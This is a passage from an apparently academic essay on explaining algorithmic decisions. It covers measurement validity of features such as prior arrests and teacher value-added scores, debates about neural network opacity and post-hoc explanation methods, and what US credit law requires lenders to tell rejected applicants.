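Some defenders of the causal view of validity hold that an instrument with the right causal link is valid without further conditions. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) questions whether unconditional validity makes sense. For example, offending might account for most of the differences in arrests within one evenly policed town, but for few of them across a whole country where policing varies.

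Borsboom and his co-authors want researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the score, rather than the score's correlations with other things. This advice is probably the most useful part of the causal account for someone who has to explain a decision. For arrests, the process runs from an offence to a witness who reports it, an officer who responds, an arrest and an entry in a database. At each step a researcher can ask what else affects the result. Cronbach and Meehl also listed studies of process among their methods, and they mention a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

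### Checking a teacher's score

Jacobs and Wallach brought this literature to computer scientists. They ask developers to write down a *measurement model*, a statistical model that treats a construct as a hidden variable and links it to data. Even height needs a measurement model. The simplest one treats each reading as the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. This model fails for heights reported on dating websites, where the error depends on gender because men exaggerate more often than women, and by more.

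Their most detailed example is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which many American school districts use to measure how effective teachers are. It works from changes in pupils' test scores. Leaving out random error, one of its two models treats a pupil's score in a subject as

$$y = \mu + \sum_t w_t\,\tau_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the state or district, $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$, and $w_t$ is the fraction of the pupil's teaching time that the teacher provided. The sum covers present and past teachers. If the average is 60, and two teachers with effects of +4 and −2 each provided half of a pupil's teaching time, the model predicts a score of 61. The software estimates the effects from many such scores, treating each teacher as average until the evidence shows otherwise.

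The assumptions are easier to question when they are written out. They are that a pupil's score depends only on teachers and random error, that teachers' effects add up, and that test scores capture everything that matters about teaching.

Jacobs and Wallach would check reliability first, by asking whether the score stays the same when the teacher does. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year. They then distinguish seven kinds of validity:

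| Kind of validity | What to ask | A teacher's value-added score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else, and combine the parts correctly? | Test scores leave out much of teaching, and teachers' effects may not simply add up |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? | Sarah Wysocki scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
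| Discriminant | Does it pick up other constructs? | The score should not mainly reflect how rich the pupils' families are |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | Pupils of high-scoring teachers might do better in later courses |
| Hypothesis | Does it support interesting theories about the construct? | Such unstable scores probably would not |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Districts have fired teachers, and teachers have narrowed their lessons to suit the test |

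The answers can be hard to interpret. EVAAS gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that better teachers might have avoided these schools, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequalities. Following teachers who change schools would help to decide between these explanations. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests. All of these tools would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

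Consequential validity is the most disputed item in the table. Jacobs and Wallach took it from Messick, and they count a harmful use against the measure itself. Borsboom would call this a confusion, because a thermometer does not become less accurate when somebody uses it to do harm. For explanations, it seems clearer to separate whether a score is accurate from whether its use is justified. A teacher who has lost her job will want to know both whether the score was true of her and whether it was a good enough reason to fire her.

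### When a larger share only means a better measurement

Treating features as measurements also changes how to read an attribution. Suppose a lender wants to know each applicant's usual monthly income. It has two columns, one for last month's pay and one for average pay over the four months before that. In any month, pay equals usual income plus a random error from overtime, sick days and so on. Suppose that usual income and a single month's error have equal variance across applicants, scaled here to 1. Averaging four independent errors divides the variance by four, so the four-month column has an error variance of 0.25.

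Reliability here is the fraction of a column's variance that comes from real differences between people. It is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for last month's pay and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the four-month average. The standard formula for lengthening a test, which Peh and colleagues give, produces the same result for the average of four readings that each have a reliability of 0.5: 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

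The best linear prediction of usual income gives each column a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance:

$$w_j = \frac{1/\sigma_j^2}{1/\sigma_\theta^2 + \sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the error variance of column $j$, and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of usual income. The denominator is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so last month's pay gets a weight of 1/6 and the four-month average gets 4/6. The model weights all five months equally, at 1/6 each, but four of them share a column.

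Suppose an applicant is 3 units above average in both columns. The model estimates her usual income at 2.5 units above average, with last month's pay contributing 0.5 and the four-month average contributing 2, so the average looks four times as important on a chart. If the software instead uses the known column to guess the unknown one, the contributions are 0.8 and 1.7, which is a smaller gap. Either way, she might conclude that the lender hardly cares about her latest pay, even though both columns measure her usual income. If the lender replaced last month's pay with an average over four further months, both weights would become 4/9 and the two columns would look equally important, but her usual income would matter to the lender exactly as much as before.

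The model should rely more on the better measurement, but it is a mistake to read the shares as a ranking of what matters in an applicant's life. The lender could avoid this mistake by adding the two shares and reporting 2.5 for income. *Pyreal* adds shares this way when an engineer has split one category into several columns. But when two columns merely correlate, someone has to establish that they measure the same construct. Correlation is not enough to establish this, since thunder and lightning correlate but are different things.

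So far the model has been predicting usual income itself. Real models predict a label, which has errors of its own. The best weights stay the same if those errors are unrelated to the features, but if they are related, the worse measurement can get the larger weight.

Imagine a model of offending with two features that have the same error variances as before, 1 for prior arrests and 0.25 for a careful confidential survey. The label is new arrests. Heavy policing in a neighbourhood raises both prior and new arrests, so suppose that their errors have a covariance of 0.5. The best weights, $a$ for prior arrests and $b$ for the survey, then have to satisfy

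$$2a + b = 1.5, \qquad a + 1.25\,b = 1$$

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the features, and those on the right are the features' covariances with the label. The solution is $a$ = 7/12 and $b$ = 4/12. Without the shared error, the weights would have been 1/6 and 4/6. The error makes prior arrests look nearly twice as important as the survey, although they measure offending much less accurately. Testing the model on fresh data would not reveal the problem, because the shared error helps the model predict new arrests.

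### Doubts about validation

Some critics think that psychologists are poor guides to measurement. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Joel Michell argues that psychologists accepted without serious testing that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, and then ignored the fact that they had not tested it. In 1901, three years before psychometrics began, the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions that an attribute must meet before anyone can measure it with real numbers. According to Michell's *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the psychometrics curriculum has left out the theory that grew out of Hölder's work.

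A linear formula adds and multiplies features, so it matters whether they measure quantities. If the number of arrests stands for how dangerous someone is, a formula that adds the same amount for each arrest assumes that the step from none to one means as much as the step from two to three. Danger might have an order but no amounts, like the finishing places in a race. In defence of psychometrics, some modern models of test answers would fit the data badly if the attribute were not a quantity. Checking the fit tests that assumption together with several others, but scientists can seldom test a hypothesis entirely on its own. A lender or a court can avoid part of the problem by checking whether outcomes change by the same amount with each extra arrest. That would show whether the formula predicts well, though not whether danger is a quantity.

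Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, make a complaint that probably matters more in practice. They defend construct validation in theory, describing it as a process in which researchers adjust a concept, a questionnaire and their background knowledge until all three fit together. Physicists arrived at a good measure of temperature in roughly this way. But Alexandrova and Haybron find that well-being researchers rely on statistics and neglect the question of what well-being is.

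One example is PANAS, a 20-item questionnaire that many psychologists use to measure happiness. People report whether they feel alert, attentive, strong or inspired, among other things, but not whether they feel joyful, sad, anxious or at peace. Its developers chose these items by starting with a long list of English mood words and using *factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together, to cut the list down until extra words made no real difference to the results. Engineers pick features in a similar way. A column can be included in the child welfare tool because it helps predict removals from home, even if it gives a screener no information about danger to a child.

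Correlations with other variables don't establish that a measure is valid either, because nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else. People's ratings of their lives correlate more closely with income and material comfort, while their reported moods correlate more closely with respect, friendship and control over their time. Both patterns look plausible, and the statistics cannot show which measure is better. Alexandrova and Haybron would add a requirement of *normative validity*, which means that a measure must reflect whatever makes the construct worth caring about. They admit that philosophers disagree about what that is, and suggest that researchers at least discuss it briefly when they publish a measure.

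Others blame the practice rather than the theory. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben responds similarly to Borsboom's complaint about loose networks, arguing that it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can give a language model any number of them. Lenders and hospitals are somewhere in between. They have many columns of data about the same people, but often lack the evidence they most need, such as why somebody moved house.

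### What to establish about "prior arrests"

Suppose that a court's risk tool gives "prior arrests: 3" as the largest reason for a defendant's high score. The accounts of validity disagree about what validity is, but they overlap a good deal in what they would have somebody find out. A validity argument for this feature would contain:

1. A statement of what the judge may infer from the 3. "The police have arrested this man three times" needs far less evidence than "this man has often broken the law".
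2. An account of how an event becomes an entry, including whether dropped charges and mistaken arrests stay in the count.
3. A test of reliability, such as having two clerks search for the same people, or comparing the court's database with the arresting officers' own files.
4. Evidence from outside the arrest system, such as confidential surveys, that people with higher counts have offended more. Predicting new arrests would not be enough.
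5. A serious attempt to support rival readings, above all that the count reflects where the police patrol. This includes checking that it relates to offending in the same way in every group, the condition that statisticians call measurement invariance.
6. A note on the size of the share, saying which other columns measure the same construct and whether the label has errors in common with this one.
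7. A reason to think that the inference in the first step, if it holds, justifies what the court does with it.

If the argument fails at the fourth or fifth step, the court can still keep the feature. It can tell the judge that the police have arrested the man three times and that this number supports no further conclusion. That would be better than an explanation that leaves the judge to guess what the number means.

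Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that this kind of validation takes time. No agency will write 461 validity arguments for a tool like Colorado's. A sensible agency would start with the features that affect the scores most, and identifying them requires knowing how the model uses its features.

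## The case that opacity is still the main limit

An agency that wants to validate the most important columns of a linear formula like Colorado's can identify them from the weights and how much each column varies. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Defenders of readable models conclude that opacity is the first obstacle, since people cannot check what a feature means for a decision until they know that the model relies on it. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart developed much of the basis for this view in a reply to Sullivan.

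### Sullivan's two theses

Räz and Beisbart find two claims in Sullivan's argument. The first, which they call the positive thesis, is that people can understand a phenomenon with a machine-learning model only if there is a suitable link between the model and the phenomenon. The second, the negative thesis, is that people do not need to understand how such models work any better than they do now. Sullivan asserted both by writing that a lack of evidence for the link, not a model's complexity, primarily limits understanding.

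Räz and Beisbart accept the positive thesis but point out that Sullivan's comparison of three equally opaque networks supports only that thesis. The negative thesis therefore has to depend on Sullivan's other arguments, that a network resembles a program for computing factorials and that developers already know roughly what their networks respond to.

A short rule gives the factorial of every whole number, so anyone can check whether a program computes it correctly. Räz and Beisbart contrast this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The standard collection of such digits has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels by 28. Even if every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

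$$2^{28 \times 28} = 2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$$

One might say that the network implements the correct classifier, which gives each image the digit that a person would see in it, or that it implements whatever function it actually computes. Researchers know neither function in the way that they know the factorial. Nobody can write down the correct classifier, and researchers know its value only for labelled images. They can run the function that the network computes on any image, but they sometimes cannot predict how the answer will change if they alter the image slightly.

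The loan formula is much more like the factorial. If no applicant has more than nine late payments or nine address changes, there are only 100 combinations, and the lender could print its decision for each on one page. Schelling's model is also closer to the factorial than a network is, because Schelling himself chose the rule for moving and people can reason about its effects, whereas a network's rules come out of training.

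Sullivan's reply to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, suggests an answer. A program that draws a subway map has to get the connections between stations right, but how it computes them makes no difference to passengers. Sullivan holds that people need to know the general goal of an algorithm, while the steps below that level are usually implementation. She calls the different kinds of opacity "a red herring" and thinks the real question is which facts about a model people need to reduce link uncertainty. But she accepts that the importance of each feature is one of the more relevant facts, so the negative thesis depends on how well people can find out which features are important.

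### What a saliency map leaves out

Sullivan relied partly on saliency maps for this. Räz and Beisbart have two objections to them, and the simpler one is that a saliency map describes only one case. Mathematically, the map gives each part of the input the slope of the output at that point:

$$s_j(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the function the network computes, and $s_j$ is how fast its output changes with input $j$ at the case $x$.

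Suppose a lender adds 5 points to an applicant's risk score for every address change after the second. For someone who has moved once, the slope of the score with respect to address changes is 0, so moving seems not to matter. For someone who has moved four times, the slope is 5. Both slopes are correct, but neither shows that the rule changes after two moves. A few more cases would reveal this when only one column is involved, but when thousands of pixels interact, researchers might need an enormous number of maps of these slopes to work out how the network behaves in general.

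The other objection is that a saliency map may not describe the one case correctly. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks, one that scrambles a model's learned parameters and one that scrambles its training data, to see whether the maps change. A method that produces much the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one cannot be showing what the network learned, and some widely used methods failed the checks. Räz and Beisbart accept that a saliency map can expose a fault, such as reliance on a proxy, but they warn that a map that looks fine does not show that the model is fine. This matters to anyone using the map to decide which features to validate.

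### How much understanding people want

Räz and Beisbart say that the verdict on the negative thesis also depends on what counts as understanding. In Sullivan's examples, they find that a network can predict accurately, supply a how-possibly explanation, and point researchers towards something worth investigating. If understanding means only getting useful hints for further research, current networks already provide it, and the negative thesis is true but not very interesting. Räz and Beisbart also allow that networks can give people some *objectual understanding*, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected and may involve only correlations.

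*Explanatory understanding* requires more. Someone who has it knows, or nearly knows, the correct explanation of why something happens. Räz and Beisbart think opaque networks fall well short of providing this. Deep Patient, for example, did not even describe a possible cause of any disease.

Räz and Beisbart's main argument starts from the puzzle of why networks work on new data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in standard image collections. Networks still learned the shuffled labels for the training images, which they could do only by memorising them, because the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures. Yet networks trained on the true labels do well on images they have never seen, which memorisation alone cannot explain. Existing theory could not account for the difference, and in 2022 there was still no agreed explanation. Räz and Beisbart argue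 that if nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, in which case it gives no how-actually explanation.

They suggest that mathematical guarantees that limit a network's errors would help, because a network with a good guarantee would probably not rely on spurious correlations. This seems too optimistic, because such guarantees usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. The pneumonia network could have had an excellent guarantee for new records from the same hospitals and still recommended sending asthma patients home, which is a failure of the link between the network and the world.

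Räz and Beisbart anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that people also need to know which features a network picks up and how it combines them for any input, and that this is knowledge about the model itself. They add that the two problems are not independent, because learning more about a model can reveal a bad link to the world, and people can also discover what a model is doing by learning more about the world. This is the most persuasive part of their reply, but it also makes it harder to say that either problem is the main one.

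Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), is more conciliatory. He considers scientists who can train a network and run it but know little about what happens inside. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather only slightly less well than a leading conventional model, although their developers used almost no knowledge of meteorology. He writes out the reasoning of such a network roughly like this:

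1. At a certain time, the weather variables have these values.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way that the network computes.
3. So at a later time, the variables will have those values.

An explanation normally has to contain a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that unifies many phenomena. The second step might contain one of these, but the scientists cannot tell. They may have good reason to think that the network contains an explanation, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the location, but they cannot use the explanation until they have it themselves. Conventional weather simulations are different because their developers build the equations for moving air into them.

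Researchers sometimes find a law inside a network. One team trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws, so Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) draws the related conclusion that work with generic networks lacks the steps scientists usually take to connect a model to its target, but that a design based on theory can help supply the connection. Beisbart still thinks scientists can use an ordinary network to learn facts that belong in an explanation, provided they investigate it thoroughly.

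### Sullivan's later position

Sullivan has also given opacity a larger role over time. Sullivan distinguishes an *external* problem of opacity, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, from an *internal* one, the need to verify that claims about what the model implies are true of the model. Scientists need such claims before they can test a model against the world, for example that it would have classified a mole as healthy if the pigment had been more even. In many traditional models, scientists build such dependencies in on purpose. With a neural network, they have to extract them after training, and what they extract may not describe the network.

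Saliency maps for the network built to predict sexual orientation suggested that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle. The claim to test was therefore about grooming, and evidence about facial structure would have been largely irrelevant. Sullivan thinks that a network with such potential for harm needs closer internal checking than one that recognizes handwritten digits, even if the more reliable methods take much more computing power.

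Sullivan still maintains that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details, but somebody has to find out what those features are. In a later comparison between neural networks and highly simplified models such as Schelling's, she describes two steps. An interpretability method translates the network's weights into features that people can understand, and then people connect those features to the phenomenon. She allows that opacity might start to cause trouble here, since the methods also simplify and can do it badly. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) found this problem in leading measures of feature importance and in counterfactual explanations, such as the bank's statement that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She calls it "idealization failure" and suggests remedies.

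So Sullivan and her critics now agree that somebody has to identify the features. They disagree mainly about how hard that is.

### Not knowing what a network has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge gives a reason to think it can be very hard. He distinguishes *how-opacity*, which is ignorance of how a network changes in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which is ignorance of what it has learned from the data.

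His main examples come from particle physics. In one test on simulated collisions, researchers gave several kinds of model low-level measurements, such as a particle's momentum across the beam. They then added quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The added quantities improved the other models a lot but the deep networks only modestly, and the deep networks did better than the rest even without them. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned the same information from the measurements. An explanation that listed only the measurements would have left out the quantities that much of the networks' performance depended on.

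Another team found a way to check for such a quantity. They reweighted simulated collisions so that every value of the mass was equally common, which removed the information about mass, and measured how much worse the network performed. The network could no longer distinguish the traces of one version of a hypothetical particle from the background. It could still partly distinguish those of another version until the team also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart, so it had evidently been using both quantities.

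The team learned this without studying how the network changed during training, which supports Boge's claim that how-opacity and what-opacity are separate problems. But they could remove only quantities they had thought of. Boge worries most about networks used to find patterns in unlabelled data when theory gives little guidance, because scientists may then have no concept for what the network has found. Similarly, a lending network might combine the dates of house moves and missed payments into a quantity that no column heading describes. Validating "address changes" would then be of limited help in understanding the network.

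Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, makes a different distinction. A model has *inference-opacity* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training-opacity* if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. To find what causes opacity, Søgaard takes small models that people can easily follow, adds one property at a time, and asks whether each addition makes the models opaque.

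Size alone can make a model opaque. A reader can see that four positive words outweigh two negative ones in a short film review, but nobody can keep track of thousands of words on each side. By this test, even a linear formula becomes opaque if it is long enough, so Colorado's model, with its 461 features, is less readable than the word "linear" suggests. Non-linearity is not enough to make a model opaque, since most people can follow a tax that starts above a threshold.

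Training-opacity arises when a model learns from small batches of data and the order of the batches affects the result. If two copies of a network learn from the same data in a different order, different training cases will influence their predictions. This also makes it harder to explain what a feature means. A lender that wanted to know why its network penalises people who move could not reliably identify the past borrowers responsible.

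Søgaard also concludes that a small model does not become opaque when its parts have no defined meaning. The loan formula, for instance, stays readable no matter how unclear its address column is.

### Finding the feature before asking what it means

People have to know that the model used a feature before they can ask whether it meant what it seemed to mean in a particular decision. They can't see this in an opaque model, so they depend on *post-hoc* methods, which explain a model after training without making it simpler. If the method picks out the wrong feature, people will check the meaning of that feature instead of the one the model used.

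If the Colorado agency replaced its formula with a neural network and could validate only 20 of its 461 columns, it would have to choose them by feature attribution. Different attribution methods can rank the columns differently. If only 8 of those 20 were among the 20 columns that most affected the scores, the agency would spend 60% of its effort on less important columns and leave 12 of the most influential ones unchecked.

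According to Sullivan, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions, because the methods for explaining them can mislead. For example, a saliency map can look the same for several classes, so it may not show why the network chose one of them. Rudin recommended using models that people can in principle interpret and that predict about as well as opaque ones.

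Post-hoc explanations are likely to mislead sometimes, because an explanation that is simpler than the model usually has to leave something out. If it leaves nothing out, the model was needlessly complicated, and people could use the explanation instead. Søgaard compares this with summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to omit more than a full-page one. Making the network smaller doesn't help much. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of the parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

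Rudin's advice works best when a readable model is available. Søgaard points out that the alternative to an opaque network is often a person, and people are opaque too. He imagines a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. Eyebrows may influence her diagnoses without her knowing, and asking her would not establish whether they do.

For many newer systems, nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge this about large language models, among others, in *Position* (2026). They still prefer readable models where feasible. Where they are not feasible, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

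### Are post-hoc methods reliable?

Moshkovitz and colleagues are critical of these methods, including sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for isolating the internal features of networks. They write that researchers have shown the methods to be unreliable, very sensitive to arbitrary design choices, or misused in practice. They cite studies from 2019 to 2025 for this claim and did not retest the methods themselves. They add evidence about how people develop and use the methods.

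They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. According to the language model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Just over half claimed to test *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation matches what the model does. Only 11% included a study with users.

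The group also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because of rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
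| Found the methods significantly or moderately helpful | 76.5% |

The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the last two rows together mean that some people must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to judge their quality.

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by scrambling the model's weights and seeing whether the explanation changes, by altering the inputs the explanation picks out and seeing whether the output changes, or by retraining the model without those inputs. These tests measure different things, and the same explanation method can pass one and fail another. So the evidence shows fairly well that people often cannot tell whether a post-hoc explanation is right, but it does not show how often such explanations are wrong, which we would need to know to conclude that opacity is the main limit.

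### How far the priority argument goes

The argument is strongest when a model has hundreds of columns or constructs its own quantities from raw data, and much weaker when there are only a few columns. The lender has two, and it could investigate what both measure before training any model.

People have also spotted likely problems with the meaning of input features in models they could not read, such as Deep Patient and the network trained on dating photographs. People can therefore sometimes find a fault without being able to read the model, but in practice they may need to read it, as the pneumonia case showed.

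It also does not follow that opacity is the bigger obstacle just because people have to deal with it first. Let $p$ be the chance that an explanation names the feature that really drove a decision, and $q$ the chance that a reader who sees the right name draws the right conclusion about the person. If the reader needs both, the chance of success is

$$p \times q$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, readers succeed 40% of the time. Making the model perfectly readable would raise this to 50%, while settling what the feature means would raise it to 80%. Swapping the two values would swap these gains. On this simple picture, opacity is the main limit when $p$ is smaller than $q$. The surveys by Moshkovitz and colleagues measured neither $p$ nor $q$. For a model that people can already read, $p$ is 1, so only $q$ can be improved.

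Making a model readable does not in itself change $q$. If the lender replaced a network with the loan formula, its staff could see that each address change adds two points and might ask whether that is fair to students. This would be a gain, because they might never have asked that about the network. But they still could not tell why a particular applicant had moved. The lender would have to find that out separately, and it could give the information to a network as easily as to a formula.

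## The case that an explanation need only describe the model

According to the most modest of the four positions, an explanation need only describe which inputs the system used and how it used them, regardless of what those inputs mean. If a lender investigates why its applicants move house, that research on its customers may be worth doing, but it is not part of explaining a decision. Supporters need not be operationalists, since they can accept that a feature may measure something badly and still leave that problem to others.

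An itemised bill is a similar kind of report. A customer doesn't need to know why tyres cost what they do to check that a garage charged her for four of them and added up the prices correctly.

### What people can do with a bare description

People can successfully predict with variables that they cannot interpret. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off, in nanometres:

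$$\lambda = 364.56 \times \frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}$$

With $n$ = 3 the formula gives 656.2, and with $n$ = 4 it gives 486.1, both very close to the measured values. It also gave the right wavelengths for lines that Balmer had not used to construct it. But to Balmer, $n$ was just a whole number that made the arithmetic work. Niels Bohr connected it with the energy levels of the electron only in 1913. If someone had asked Balmer why the formula gave 656.2, he could have explained the calculation exactly, but he could not have explained anything beyond it.

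A lender can likewise test its formula on borrowers it left out of the training data. It has to keep repeating the test because people vary, whereas every hydrogen atom has the same energy levels. But the test requires only scores and repayment records, not an account of what moving house means.

A description of the rule is also easy to check. If the lender shows the applicant who scored 17 its formula, its cut-off of 15 and her recorded values, she can calculate her score herself. If she gets a different number, somebody has made a mistake or told her something false. But she would need a research project to check whether address changes measure unstable finances.

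She can also correct a wrong entry. Perhaps her bank wrote one address in two ways, and the credit agency counted the second version as a new home. With two address changes instead of three, her score falls from 17 to 15 and she gets the loan. She can make this complaint, and the lender can accept it, without either of them having a theory of creditworthiness.

### Jensen on mechanism uncertainty

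Sullivan's work challenges this position. If people learn little from a model without evidence that connects it to the world, a description of the model alone leaves out what they most need. The philosopher Jensen replies that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain, and so leads people to expect too much of them.

Sullivan compares neural networks with Schelling's checkerboard, and holds that they give how-possibly explanations until somebody reduces the link uncertainty. Jensen thinks *phenomenological models* are a better comparison. These describe an observed regularity but not what produces it, as Balmer's formula did. Schelling made up his rule for moving, so other people had to find out whether anyone behaves that way. Engineers fit a machine-learning model to observations from the start, so it already has an empirical basis. Jensen thinks people instead lack knowledge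 of the causes behind the statistical connections the model has found, and calls this *mechanism uncertainty*.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They argue that people build machine-learning models mostly without regard to the theories of the field they are used in, although the models still depend on theory in a weak sense.

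If Jensen is right, link uncertainty is not the problem with a model like Deep Patient. Its developers' tests were good evidence that it was picking up something real. But more evidence of that kind would not explain why certain patterns in the records came before certain diseases. To learn that, the developers would have to study the causes directly. Until then, they may be able to get only a description of the regularity from the model, which is roughly what supporters of the modest position believe.

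But Jensen's argument gives them only limited help. Jensen is writing about scientific models, and agrees that mechanism uncertainty prevents a deeper understanding of the phenomenon. The empirical basis also consists of records. The lender's formula fits recorded moves and defaults, and it could fit them very well even if the count of moves included evictions, student rentals and escapes from violence. There would then be no single mechanism to discover, because different kinds of moves would be associated with default for different reasons, or not at all. A feature without stable meaning is therefore one source of mechanism uncertainty, and this is the same problem that Sullivan described as a weak link.

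### Andrews on theory-free science

A more extreme version of the claim that prediction can do without meaning is that machine learning lets scientists do without theory. A report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute describes the standard method as looking for patterns in a large data set without considering where the data came from or what anyone already knows about the subject. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) calls the aspiration to do without theory the *theory-free ideal*, and argues that nobody can achieve it and that scientists who try tend to do bad science.

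One argument concerns *induction*, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Suppose a lender knows that borrowers with no moves, one move and two moves all repaid, and wants to predict whether borrowers with three moves will repay. If it treats every possible pattern of repayment as equally likely, borrowers with three moves repay in half of the patterns that fit its records and default in the other half, so no method of prediction can do better than a coin toss. Mathematical results called the *no free lunch theorems* are based on this idea. To do better, the lender has to assume something, such as that people with similar numbers of moves behave similarly.

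Somebody could make that assumption without knowing anything about housing or debt, so it fits the weak dependence on theory that Termine and colleagues accept. Andrews uses "theory" broadly enough to include any prior concept of the subject, so some of the disagreement between them is probably about what the word means.

Andrews also argues that a number in a table refers to something in the world only because people decided what to record and how to interpret it, and that a trained network represents whatever it does because of those decisions. Engineers often receive data sets that others assembled, so much of this interpretation is done before they begin. In the loan example, somebody decided that a night shelter or a refuge counts as an address.

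AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is an example of scientists using theory successfully. Its developers gave it sets of related sequences, because amino acids that vary together are often in contact in the folded protein. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins and penalised it in training for predicting chemical bonds with the wrong geometry.

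The failure comes from research on gene activity in single cells. The data can cover thousands of genes in millions of cells, so researchers compress them in two stages into a two-dimensional plot and interpret the clusters of points as groups of similar cells. They have promoted the method as data-driven and free of human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied it to a shape they already knew. Nobody could have recovered the shape from the plot, which also showed groupings that did not exist.

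These cases also differ in whether the results can be tested. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with structures found by experiment, while researchers who explore gene activity usually have no right answer to compare a plot with. The contrast may therefore reflect the value of testing as much as that of theory, and a lender, like AlphaFold's developers, can test its predictions.

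Andrews's point about data is harder to avoid, and it affects what counts as a complete description. A lender that reports "address changes: 3" without saying that it counts temporary addresses has left out part of its procedure. Supporters of the modest position should want the explanation to include the counting rule, even if they don't want it to cover what the count means.

### US law: the factor, without the reason it counts

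Credit law shows how this position works in practice, because regulators and judges have had to decide how much a lender must tell an applicant it turns down. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that lenders cannot just cite their internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must also be accurate. According to the CFPB, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of ticking "insufficient credit references", the closest option on a sample form.

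The official comments on the regulation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, are very close to the modest position. Under them, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name the age of an applicant's car if that was a main reason for refusal, even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

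The comments also describe two acceptable ways to choose which factors to name. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice of comparison can change which factors the lender names, just as it can change the result of feature attribution. For the applicant who scored 17, suppose that those who just pass, with a score of 15, average one late payment and 3.5 address changes.

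| Comparison | Late payments | Address changes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 points worse | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 points worse | Address changes |
| Applicants who just passed | 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 points worse | 2 × (3 − 3.5) = 1 point better | Late payments |

Under the second method, the lender would have no reason to mention address changes. Both answers describe the same formula correctly, but an applicant who receives only one would not know the other was possible.

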